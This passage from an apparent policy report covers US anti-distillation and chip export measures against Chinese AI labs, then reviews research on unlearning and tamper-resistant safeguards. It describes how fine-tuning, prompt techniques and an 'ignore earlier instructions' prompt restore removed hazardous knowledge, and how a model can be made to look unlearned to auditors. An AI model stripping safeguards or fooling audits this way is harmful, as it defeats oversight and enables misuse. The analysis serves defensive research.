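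Sanctions might also discourage legitimate research. H.R. 8283 sets no minimum size, so a university group that trained a small model on 5,000 answers could count as an attacker if it broke the model owner's terms, just as a lab that used 20 million could. The bill exempts anything the owner has authorised and describes authorised training as a legitimate research method. But this lets the owner, who may not want outsiders to study its model closely, decide which research is legitimate. A minimum number of exchanges would protect small projects, but larger takers would then know how many questions they could safely ask through each new front company.

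The most serious objection is that the abilities have already spread. Just Security cites an analysis of the Chinese AI industry by the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, which argues that a few labs extract abilities and many others then pick them up from published methods and open-weight models. Sanctions on named companies cannot easily reach those other labs. The reply is that future American models will have new abilities worth protecting. This is reasonable, but it means the sanctions can only limit the spread of those new abilities.

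### Making the answers harder to use

A lab that wants to prevent distillation has to find the false accounts and make the answers less useful for training. Finding the accounts is difficult because resellers operate them in bulk. In February, Anthropic described a network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed distillation with ordinary customers' requests, and replaced any account that Anthropic closed. The company said it had built software to detect coordinated use and had tightened identity checks for education, research and start-up accounts, which distillers had often misused.

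The reasoning is often the most valuable part of an answer. Suppose a model solves a hard mathematics problem in 300 steps and gives the result, 42. A student model trained on all 300 steps can learn the method, but it learns little from "42" alone. Since 2024 OpenAI has therefore shown users a summary of its models' reasoning instead of the full text. Some users still try to extract the full text, and Constantin reports that OpenAI has accused users linked to Moonshot of doing so.

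The measures also burden honest customers. A summary makes it harder for them to see where a model went wrong, and strict identity checks turn some of them away. Labs could probably protect their models with less burden by warning one another about false accounts, but according to an essay in Just Security, American companies share little of this information because they fear breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute, which employs the essay's author, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance that would let them share more.

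### Limiting the chips that Chinese companies can rent

American rules have restricted shipments of the most advanced chips to China since 2022. Chinese labs got around the restrictions by renting the chips in other countries. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) relays a report that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to the development of Kimi K3. The Commerce Department closed much of this route with a rule on remote access on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

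Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up over all the chips. Each chip's total is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so it counts for about 15,800 units, and the threshold is about 760 H100s. Cornelißen puts it at about 750, or 330 of the newer B200s.

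The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre begins to supply Chinese companies above the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it bought the chips for another purpose. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The Bureau of Industry and Security will consider applications case by case. It exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. It also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions.

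Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence as well, unless the customer is an American company and the exporter files reports. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) also describes greater scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres. Such centres can be difficult to supervise. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the company Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Malaysian data centre. It also reports that Malaysia plans to alert its data centres about companies on US blacklists.

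A Chinese lab could still rent 700 H100s from each of several data centres. This would be a poor way to train a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and the rule counts centres that share work over a network as one. It would work much better for serving customers, since each centre can run its own copy of the finished model and answer a share of the questions. The limit also applies to all of a centre's embargoed customers combined, so a lab would have to find centres with few other Chinese clients.

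The United States has not entirely closed off direct sales either. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register set conditions for licensing exports of certain advanced chips to China. One condition caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what American customers receive.

### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

Reuters reported on 26 November that the measures were slowing two of China's leading labs. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter said this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. Z.AI then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said the chip rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later.

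Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. According to the Reuters story carried by The Business Times, Moonshot expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027. The company is trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to Constantin. Z.AI is less exposed because it has partly opened its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips.

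The chip rule can't be why GLM-5.5 missed its November date, because it had been in force for one week when Reuters published its report, and existing suppliers have until February to comply. The delays attributed to the rule are forecasts, and Moonshot's assumes the worst case. The safeguards are the only measure with a reported effect so far, and the claim that they delayed GLM-5.5 comes from one anonymous person.

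That person may be right, but people whose company is behind schedule often prefer to blame someone else. GLM-5.5 is also four times the size of the model on which Z.AI built its previous release, GLM-5.4, and large models are often late for reasons unrelated to US policy. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 on 23 November and says that a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If so, the company can still improve its models while it waits.

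It is also unclear how much distillation matters to these labs. A US official told Reuters that it is the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work disagreed, and gave as much weight to engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If they are right, even perfect safeguards would slow the labs only somewhat.

The effects will be even harder to separate from now on. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the government and the American labs as clamping down at the same time. The difference between the two Chinese companies may help separate the effects. If Moonshot falls far behind during 2027 while Z.AI recovers with its own data centre, the chip rule is the likely cause. If both fall behind, the safeguards become a better explanation, although Chinese chips might just be too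 slow.

There is some independent evidence that Chinese customers are leaving, or at least that data centres expect them to. The Business Times quotes an index in which the hourly rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. It also links to a report that Asian data centres are looking for American clients to replace Chinese demand. The 7 per cent fall in price could have other causes, though.

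When OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became harder to distil, Moonshot reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's. This is the most useful detail for comparing threats with denial, because a company that feared American sanctions would hardly have responded by distilling the models of two more American companies. The safeguards at least made Moonshot change its method, though they also moved the problem to developers whose models were easier to copy. All the major labs would need good safeguards for this kind of denial to work.

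This is stronger evidence against unenforced threats than against sanctions. In nine months the government published accusations, a memorandum and a warning, and Congress considered two bills, but apparently no lab was penalized for distillation. Moonshot could reasonably conclude that the chance of punishment was small. If Commerce had put one lab on the Entity List in May and blocked its property in July, the others might have behaved differently.

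### Whether chip limits would bind a thief

Moonshot and Z.AI need computing power because they are still making their next models. Someone who steals finished weights can skip that stage. The new rule is meant to restrict "training or running" advanced models, but running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

Suppose a thief has a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, so the file is about 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 has the same computing speed as the H100 but more memory, 141 gigabytes, so a standard server with eight of them has 8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes. The model fits, leaving about 128 gigabytes for the software and for active conversations. If each conversation takes a gigabyte, the server can handle about 100 at once.

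Such a server counts for only about 1 per cent of the limit in the Commerce rule. A larger model needs more memory, but newer chips have more. Eight B300s have about 2,300 gigabytes, enough for Kimi K3, and would cost about $58 an hour, or $1,400 a day, at the late-November price.

The table compares the limit of about 760 chips with what a holder of the trillion-parameter model might want to do. It assumes that each server handles 100 conversations, that retraining every weight takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, and that a chip in training achieves 40 per cent of its top speed of about a quadrillion operations per second.

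| What the holder wants to do | H200 chips needed | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the file | None | – |
| Hold 100 conversations at once | 8 | 1% |
| Retrain every weight on a small set of examples | At least 120 | 16% |
| Hold 10,000 conversations at once | 800 | Just above |
| Hold 100,000 conversations at once | 8,000 | Over 10 times |
| Train a new model with 10^26 operations in six months | About 16,000 | About 21 times |

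The limit would therefore stop a thief from building a successor to the stolen model, or from offering the stolen model to the public on the scale of the largest chatbots. A smaller business could stay below the limit with about 94 servers, enough for 9,400 conversations at once. If each customer used the model for half an hour a day, and usage were spread evenly over the day, the business could serve about 450,000 customers without its data centre needing a licence.

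A criminal group could use all 100 conversations on one server for itself, for example as 100 agents looking for weaknesses in different companies' computers day and night. It could also easily fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards, especially since methods that need less computing train a small add-on and leave most of the weights unchanged.

A lower limit would catch more of this use, but to stop a thief from running the trillion-parameter model, regulators would have to license nearly every eight-chip server, including those of hospitals and universities. They would also have to deal with servers that people already own and with chips made in China. Shrinking the weights to half a byte each would cut the file to about 500 gigabytes, which four H200s could hold.

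The rule also doesn't require the information needed to find a stolen model. A data centre must find out where a customer is headquartered and who owns it, but not which model the customer intends to run. A company based in France or Brazil could rent a thousand chips to run a stolen model without exceeding the remote-access rule's limit, which applies only to customers with headquarters or a parent in Macau or an embargoed country.

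## Experiments: removing knowledge from a trained model

Unlearning changes a trained model to remove some knowledge or ability, such as knowing how to make a virus more contagious. It works only on a copy that the person doing it controls, so if a developer removes this knowledge from its own model after a theft, the stolen copy still has it.

Unlearning can still help in two situations. A developer can do it before any theft, so that whoever takes the file gets a less dangerous model. A court can also order a holder within its reach to do it, as a milder alternative to destroying the whole model.

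Unlearning in advance helps only if the thief takes the unlearned version. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) suggest that developers serve an unlearned model to the public and keep an unrestricted one for approved users such as virologists and security professionals. An intruder who gets deep enough into the developer's network can still take the unrestricted model. The arrangement works better if the developer sends only the unlearned version to outside cloud hosts and keeps the unrestricted one on a few well-guarded machines.

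An order to unlearn best suits a company that distilled another company's model or trained on unlawful data. Someone who copied an entire model should delete it instead.

### What counts as forgetting

The usual standard for removing knowledge is a model trained without the unwanted data. Suppose a company must remove the influence of some training data from a model. It could discard the model and train a new one on the remaining data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should speak of machine unlearning only when the altered model is practically indistinguishable from that new one.

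Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so the definition compares probabilities. One common version requires that, for any set S of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in S] + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the two procedures are equally likely to produce any given model. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no result is more than about 10.5 per cent likelier under one procedure than under the other. Checking this directly for a frontier model would take many full training runs, which nobody will pay for.

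Developers can train separate parts of a model on separate data, so that they later need to retrain only one part instead of the whole model. They have to plan this before training, and *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) notes that the resulting model makes more errors.

Even perfect retraining without the copied data may leave the ability in place. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) uses "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour they represent. If a lab trained its model on 100,000 mathematics solutions copied from a rival's model and a million it had bought lawfully, untraining the copied solutions would probably leave a model that is still good at mathematics.

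That may be the right result in a distillation case, because untraining removes only the head start the lab gained by copying. An order meant to protect the public has to go further, because a model's knowledge of how to make a toxin is equally dangerous whichever document it came from.

### How the methods work

In ordinary training, a program measures how badly the model predicts each piece of text, a number called the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. A method called gradient difference reverses this for the unwanted text. It adjusts the weights to minimise

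−(loss on the text to forget) + α × (loss on the text to keep)

so the model gets worse at the first kind of text while staying good at the second. The developer chooses α. If it is too small, the model loses abilities it should keep, and if it is too large, the model hardly forgets anything.

Li and colleagues developed a method, now known as RMU, that changes a model's activations, the numbers that each of its layers produces. It trains the model so that, at one layer, the activations for hazardous text shift in a chosen direction while those for ordinary text stay as they were. The first version chose the direction by comparing the model's activations when a prompt called it a novice with those when a prompt called it an expert. Later versions use a random direction.

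To test the method, they wrote the WMDP benchmark ("Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy"), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. It cost more than $200,000 to develop. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need but leave out the most sensitive details. According to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), the set now has about 3,700 questions. The table gives the percentage of questions that two models answered correctly. Guessing would score 25.

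| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous computer security | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, after | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B, before | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B, after | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

The models also lost much of their introductory virology and computer security, which doctors and defenders need.

Li and colleagues had some reason to think the knowledge was gone. A simple classifier trained on the unlearned model's activations did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for prompts that would elicit the answers succeeded on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but failed on the unlearned version after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours. The search covered only one question from each of two subjects, though.

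### Gone, or only hidden

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a better test. For example, a tester might take a model that has been made to unlearn the dates of 1,000 unrelated events, retrain it on 800 of the dates, and ask for the other 200. Since the date of one event does not reveal the date of another, a model that now gets most of the 200 right must have kept them in its weights.

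The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. After unlearning, the model was retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157 others. The questions covered dates of historical events, general knowledge and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Whenever the model had learned the facts in its original training, the unlearned model recovered at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

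That figure slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. If the original model scored 70 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent means a score of about 62, but a model that had forgotten everything would still score about 25. Even so, most of the knowledge had survived. Even when Deeb and Roger used RMU so aggressively that accuracy on the knowledge the model should have kept fell to 25 per cent, retraining brought back most of the historical dates.

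Unlearning worked better on invented birthdays that the model had learned through fine-tuning. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35 per cent, which may be little better than guessing. This is mildly encouraging for distillation cases, because a company may add copied answers to a finished model in the same way. But copied reasoning teaches a skill rather than isolated facts like birthdays. The test cannot measure whether a skill has been removed, because practising some programming problems helps with others. It also cannot prove that knowledge is gone, because a different method might still recover it.

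Later tests have mostly confirmed these results. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), every unlearning method tested on hazardous biology failed against at least some attacks, and fine-tuning was especially effective at restoring the knowledge. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an attack that, without changing any weights, returned a model's WMDP biology score to 64.7 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent before unlearning.

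*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) suggests why recovery is so easy. It compared a model's activations before and after unlearning and found that the first two-thirds of the layers had barely changed. Most of the difference was in the last layers, which turn the earlier layers' results into an answer. Unlearning seems to have left the knowledge in the model and only stopped the model from stating it.

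Some newer methods resist retraining better. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that a standard method cut Zephyr-7B's biology score to 26 per cent, but retraining on just 60 examples brought it back to 63 per cent. With the paper's own method, the score after the same retraining was 36 per cent. This is a large improvement, though a thief with a valuable model could use far more than 60 examples.

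### Training a new model on the unlearned one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model can behave as if it had forgotten something and still hold the knowledge in its weights. They trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean and another on English alone. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs almost matched. When they then trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model.

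A third model started from random weights and learned only by imitating the English-only one. It was about as slow to learn Korean as its teacher, because it had no Korean left over from earlier training.

Developers don't usually have a model that never saw the unwanted material. Lee and colleagues therefore used ordinary unlearning to suppress Korean in the bilingual model, then trained a fresh model on its outputs. This is distillation, the technique that American labs want to prevent. The fresh model learned the English but very little of the suppressed Korean.

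Training a fresh model is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random numbers

where α sets how much of the old model to discard and β sets the size of the random numbers. If α is 0, the model does not change, and if it is 1, nothing of the old model remains. Training on the unlearned model's outputs then restores the abilities that the developer wants to keep. A larger α makes the forgetting more robust but the repair more costly.

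At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. The method used 60 to 80 per cent of the computing needed for retraining, and only 0.01 per cent of the training data had to be labelled as wanted or unwanted. If the computing for the original training run cost $200 million, this method would cost about $120 million to $160 million. A company might prefer to delete its model and start again from an open-weight one.

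These figures come from very small models; the language models had 100 million parameters, 28,000 times fewer than Kimi K3. In the WMDP test, which used a model with about 2 billion parameters, the method also made relearning harder, but it lowered the general-knowledge score by almost 5 per cent, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired this model with too little data, only 0.015 per cent as much as its original training had used. They may be right, and a large developer could afford to test this with more data.

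The method is much cheaper for a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one, as many do to reduce running costs. Applying unlearning to the large model first adds little to the cost. The developer could then put the small model on outside servers with less worry about what a thief would gain.

Other researchers have since used distillation in different ways. *DUET* (2026) trains a model to behave as though a prompt had told it to avoid a subject. In a test on Harry Potter, a prompt to ignore earlier instructions raised the trained model's score on the forbidden questions only from 6.0 to 7.3. The same prompt raised the score of a model that had been given the original prompt instead of the training from 4.5 to 37.6. But a thief with the weights can also retrain the model, which this test did not cover. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation*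 (2025) tested retraining on a model that handles images. The model's accuracy on the forgotten images rose only from 29.3 to 30.6 per cent after retraining on a fifth of them.

### What a court would get

Even if unlearning worked reliably, it might not do what a court wanted. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), written by a large group of computer scientists and legal scholars, distinguishes removing the influence of training data from suppressing particular outputs. A company can do either without the other. For example, a filter can stop a model from quoting a novel while the novel still influences its other writing.

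Removing data also may not stop the unwanted output. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, but it can still produce images that closely resemble Mickey Mouse because some of those pictures are photographs people took of him. A user can also put the missing information into a prompt, and the model can then reason about it as if it had never been removed.

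The problem is worse with dangerous knowledge, which often consists of harmless pieces. Someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from school chemistry, but a model without school chemistry would be useless to many honest people. Bogen and colleagues therefore advised judges and regulators to ask for reasonable best efforts, not perfect results. They also doubted that the technical methods would improve much soon. Lee and colleagues' results are some evidence against that, at least for small models.

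*Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning "a viable alternative to complete disgorgement", which means destroying the whole model. But Deeb and Roger's results suggest that a company using common unlearning methods would keep most of the knowledge it was supposed to give up.

Another reply is that suppressing a model's answers is often enough. Yoon and colleagues accept this when the aim is only to control what users see. There is also a legal precedent. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that Google could satisfy some privacy requests by hiding search results from users in Europe without deleting the underlying data. Suppression may protect privacy well enough if a company runs the model on its own servers, but it gives little protection once a thief has the weights.

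Suppression can also let a company keep what it gained from illicit distillation. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a company that trains its model on another model's mathematical reasoning without permission. The company could make its model refuse the copied problems but keep the general skill it wanted. Under the retraining standard, the model would have to lose any part of that skill it would not have gained from the company's other data.

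The developer may not know exactly what the company copied, either. Suppose the developer has traced 60 per cent of the copied answers to suspicious accounts. The company has the full list but no reason to share it. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which methods designed for a complete list of bad data failed badly when researchers had identified only some of that data.

### What an auditor could check

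Sometimes a company can avoid unlearning. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If the company added the copied answers late, it can return to the last checkpoint before that point and repeat the rest of the training without them. This removes the answers' influence completely and may cost far less than starting again. The auditor would need the training records to confirm that no copied answers came in earlier.

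If the company wants to keep the existing model and make it unlearn the answers, an auditor can compare it with a model retrained from that checkpoint. Suppose the retrained model solves 60 per cent of a set of new mathematics problems, while the disputed model solved 80 per cent before unlearning and 78 per cent afterwards. The company has then kept nine-tenths of its advantage, even if its model refuses every problem on the developer's list.

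The auditor should also fine-tune both models on a small sample of the disputed material. If the unlearned model improves much faster than the comparison model, it probably still has the ability in a hidden form. Questions in several languages and formats would help, because *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) found that good results on ordinary questions do not show that a model will resist deliberate attempts to recover the knowledge. With only 157 questions, the margin of error on a score can be almost 8 percentage points either way, so small differences are weak evidence.

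A dishonest company could train its model to pass these tests. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that a model can appear, by several measures of its outputs, to have forgotten something while the calculation that produced the knowledge is intact. The auditor therefore needs access to the weights as well as the model's answers, and should keep the test questions secret.

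The auditor may also need the original model. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) looks for evidence of deletion by comparing a model before and after unlearning. None of the eleven existing methods it tested could forget the data, preserve other abilities, avoid revealing which data the model had trained on and give an auditor clear evidence all at once. For the comparison, a court would have to let somebody keep the original model until the audit was over, and an independent expert would be a safer choice than the company.

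No test of the new model can show that the company has deleted the old one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend giving auditors access to a company's staff, model internals, and records of how it uses its computing power. Those records could show whether a promised retraining run took place, or whether the company was still running the old model on its known servers. But Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels technically and organisationally out of reach for now.

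A court that accepts unlearning as a remedy should therefore still order the company to delete the old model, with a heavy penalty if a copy turns up later. The order should also cover the company's other models derived from it, such as smaller ones distilled from its answers, because applying unlearning to the old model does not change them.

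## Experiments: models built to resist tampering

The usual unlearning methods mostly hide a model's knowledge, and a thief can bring it back with a little retraining. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make restoring a blocked ability slow, expensive or self-defeating. If this worked on the largest models, a developer whose weights were stolen would at least know that the thief could not quickly use them to design a virus.

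### Steps, data and money

Tamper resistance is the effort that a holder of the weights needs to remove a safeguard or restore a missing ability. Researchers usually measure it in training steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights, based on a small batch of examples. The holder also needs suitable examples, so

total cost = number of steps × cost per step + cost of the examples

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran unusually long attacks on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each attack ran for about 10,000 steps, which took 17 hours on two H200 processors. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at about $200, or two cents a step. At that rate, removing a safeguard that fails after 500 steps would cost $10, and removing one that fails after 10,000 would cost $200. Although the second safeguard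 withstands twenty times as many steps, anyone who can steal a frontier model can afford to remove either.

Each training step costs more on a larger model. If the cost rises in proportion to size, 10,000 steps on a trillion-parameter model would cost about $29,000, or less if the model uses only some of its weights for each word. It is unclear whether a larger model would also need more steps, and the forum post's author knew of no rigorous study. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which may help the thief.

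Good training texts may be the expensive part of an attack. Based on the cost of the WMDP benchmark, O'Brien and colleagues think a thief might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to assemble them. Texts with the truly dangerous details, which WMDP leaves out, would be harder to obtain.

A test also has to define a successful attack. If tampering makes a model answer every question about viruses but reduces its answers to nonsense, it has restored nothing useful. Researchers usually ignore attackers who would spend a large part of what the model cost to train, since they could train their own. But a thief willing to spend just one per cent of the cost of a $200 million training run would have a budget of $2 million, which is 10,000 times the cost of O'Brien and colleagues' attack.

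### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced the best-known early method, TAR (short for Tampering Attack Resistance). The developer starts with a model that has an ordinary, easily removed safeguard. A program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps on the forbidden subject, as an attacker would. It then measures what the copy has learned and adjusts the original model's weights so that the same attack would achieve less. It does this for 750 rounds, with various simulated attacks. In symbols, the program looks for weights θ that minimise

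a × (danger of the model after an attack on θ) + b × (loss of ordinary ability in θ)

where a and b set the balance between the two aims.

The results depended heavily on how the program scored the attacked copy. When it rewarded large errors, the model learned to make enormous errors during the attacker's first few steps and then quickly recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by rewarding uncertainty, meaning predictions spread evenly over many possible words. This eventually blocked the simulated attack at every step.

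Researchers tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The unprotected model answered 70.5 per cent of the WMDP biology questions correctly. After the attacks, models with four other safeguards averaged between 61 and 66 per cent, while the TAR model averaged 35, not far above the 25 expected from guessing. TAR was less effective at preserving a model's refusals. After tampering, 64 per cent of attempts to get harmful answers from the TAR model succeeded, compared with 72.5 per cent for the standard model. The biology safeguard also lowered the model's general-knowledge score from 67 to 55 per cent before any attack.

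Another idea is a model that breaks when someone tampers with it. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces a method for building one, called SEAM. For any set of examples, a training program can calculate the direction in which to change the weights to reduce the model's errors fastest. SEAM compares this direction for harmful examples with the direction for harmless ones. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. SEAM trains the model to push this number towards −1, so each step an attacker takes towards harmful answers makes the model worse at harmless tasks. It also trains the model to unlearn harmful answers, so the attacker needs more steps and does more damage.

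On Llama 2 7B, SEAM lowered the average score on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6 to 50.8 per cent. The model remained fairly harmless after weak attacks. The strongest attack in the main experiment pushed its average on the general tests below 30 per cent, which is close to guessing on some of them. Wang and colleagues got similar results on other models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, but did not try very large ones.

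A thief who triggers SEAM's self-destruction ruins only the copy he is working on, so he can return to the stolen file and try a different attack as often as he likes. To stop him, SEAM would have to withstand every attack he might think of, but Wang and colleagues tested only a few that were designed to get around it.

### What independent tests found

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined TAR and a similar method, RepNoise. They found that small changes to an attack, such as reordering the training examples, could defeat a safeguard that had looked durable. They warned developers and policymakers against relying too much on such methods "in their current state".

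In a recent experiment, how well a defence resisted tampering depended heavily on chance. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* reports three runs of RepNoise under the same attack settings, each with a different random seed (a number that determines chance elements such as the order of the examples). The model's harmfulness scores after the attack were 16, 44 and 37. On the first run alone, RepNoise would have looked better than the paper's own method, which scored between 25 and 27 every time. A thief can repeat an attack and keep the most harmful result, so the relevant score for RepNoise is 44.

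Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, imitated a thief who tampers with a stolen model. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, and tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and tampering method. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's general-knowledge score by no more than a tenth. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the model gives specific and convincing answers to harmful requests, every model scored above 0.74.

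Five of the 21 models had defences against tampering. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the TAR model answered only 18 per cent of the general-knowledge questions correctly before any tampering, against 45 per cent for the same model without TAR. Some of this difference came from answers in the wrong format. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, offered no more resistance, reaching scores of 0.86 and 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 examples.

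Defences did better when the attack was weak and Hossain and colleagues knew it in advance. They cut one model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 by tuning one defence, Booster, against such an attack. At full strength, the attack still raised every model's harmfulness to at least 0.82, however they tuned the defence.

TAR and SEAM defend against fine-tuning, which a thief may not need. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried two well-known techniques that involve no training. The table gives their results, in per cent, for Llama 3.1 8B with the more effective technique.

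| Version of the model | Harmful requests answered before tampering | After tampering | General knowledge before tampering | Harmless requests refused before tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13 | 85 | 68.0 | 0.1 |
| With SEAM | 2 | 73 | 63.0 | 2.6 |
| With TAR | 5 | 26 | 47.4 | 2.4 |

TAR held up best on this set of requests, though on another set its figure rose from 4 to 62. Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the technique worked. This way of counting favours the attacker, but a thief can also try all 96, and ten well-chosen variants achieved on average 85 per cent as much as the full set. Kuo and colleagues also designed a defence against the technique, but in a further test at least 65 per cent of harmful requests still succeeded with the defence in place.

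These safeguards fail because they make the model less likely to answer without removing its knowledge. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is therefore an incomplete measure, since people who run a model themselves can often manipulate its prompts or internal calculations with far fewer resources than fine-tuning requires.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Developers of defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers test the best of these defences, the defences hold for several hundred steps at most. Casper and colleagues add that even attacks with thousands of steps "may only take minutes and cost tens of dollars".

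O'Brien and colleagues' attack took 17 hours on two processors. Split evenly over 64, the same work would take about half an hour, so the longer time need not contradict that estimate. At two cents a step, an attack of 2,000 steps on a model of that size would cost $40.

### Keeping the knowledge out

A developer can avoid the problem of hidden knowledge by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) after filtering out texts on dangerous biology. The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, such as "pathogen". The stricter version removed every flagged document, more than 8 per cent of the total. In the last phase of training, a gentler version used a small model to check whether each flagged document concerned the forbidden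 subjects, and removed about 5 per cent. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They also resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing biology for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles did not bring the knowledge back, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful text.

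The filtered models were much less safe when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When they supplied the relevant summary with each question, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model kept it from doing well, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

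O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the right paper for the model can also read it. This is a fair answer for a single fact, but a weaker one for an AI agent that can search thousands of papers and combine what it finds, which is the kind of help an unskilled criminal would want. But an agent that knows no virology might search badly, as a layman would. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

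There are other reasons for caution. The models were weak even for their size, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the WMDP biology questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, so they also used a version of the test that left out questions other models could guess. Casper and colleagues mention that filtering was ineffective in a test on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, so the details of the filter may matter a lot.

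Filtering also works better for facts than for general skills. A developer can leave papers on making viruses more contagious out of the training data and keep most of biology. But hacking uses much of the same knowledge as writing and repairing software, and a model without that knowledge would be of little use to programmers. The hacking abilities that led Anthropic to hold back Mythos are therefore among the hardest to filter out.

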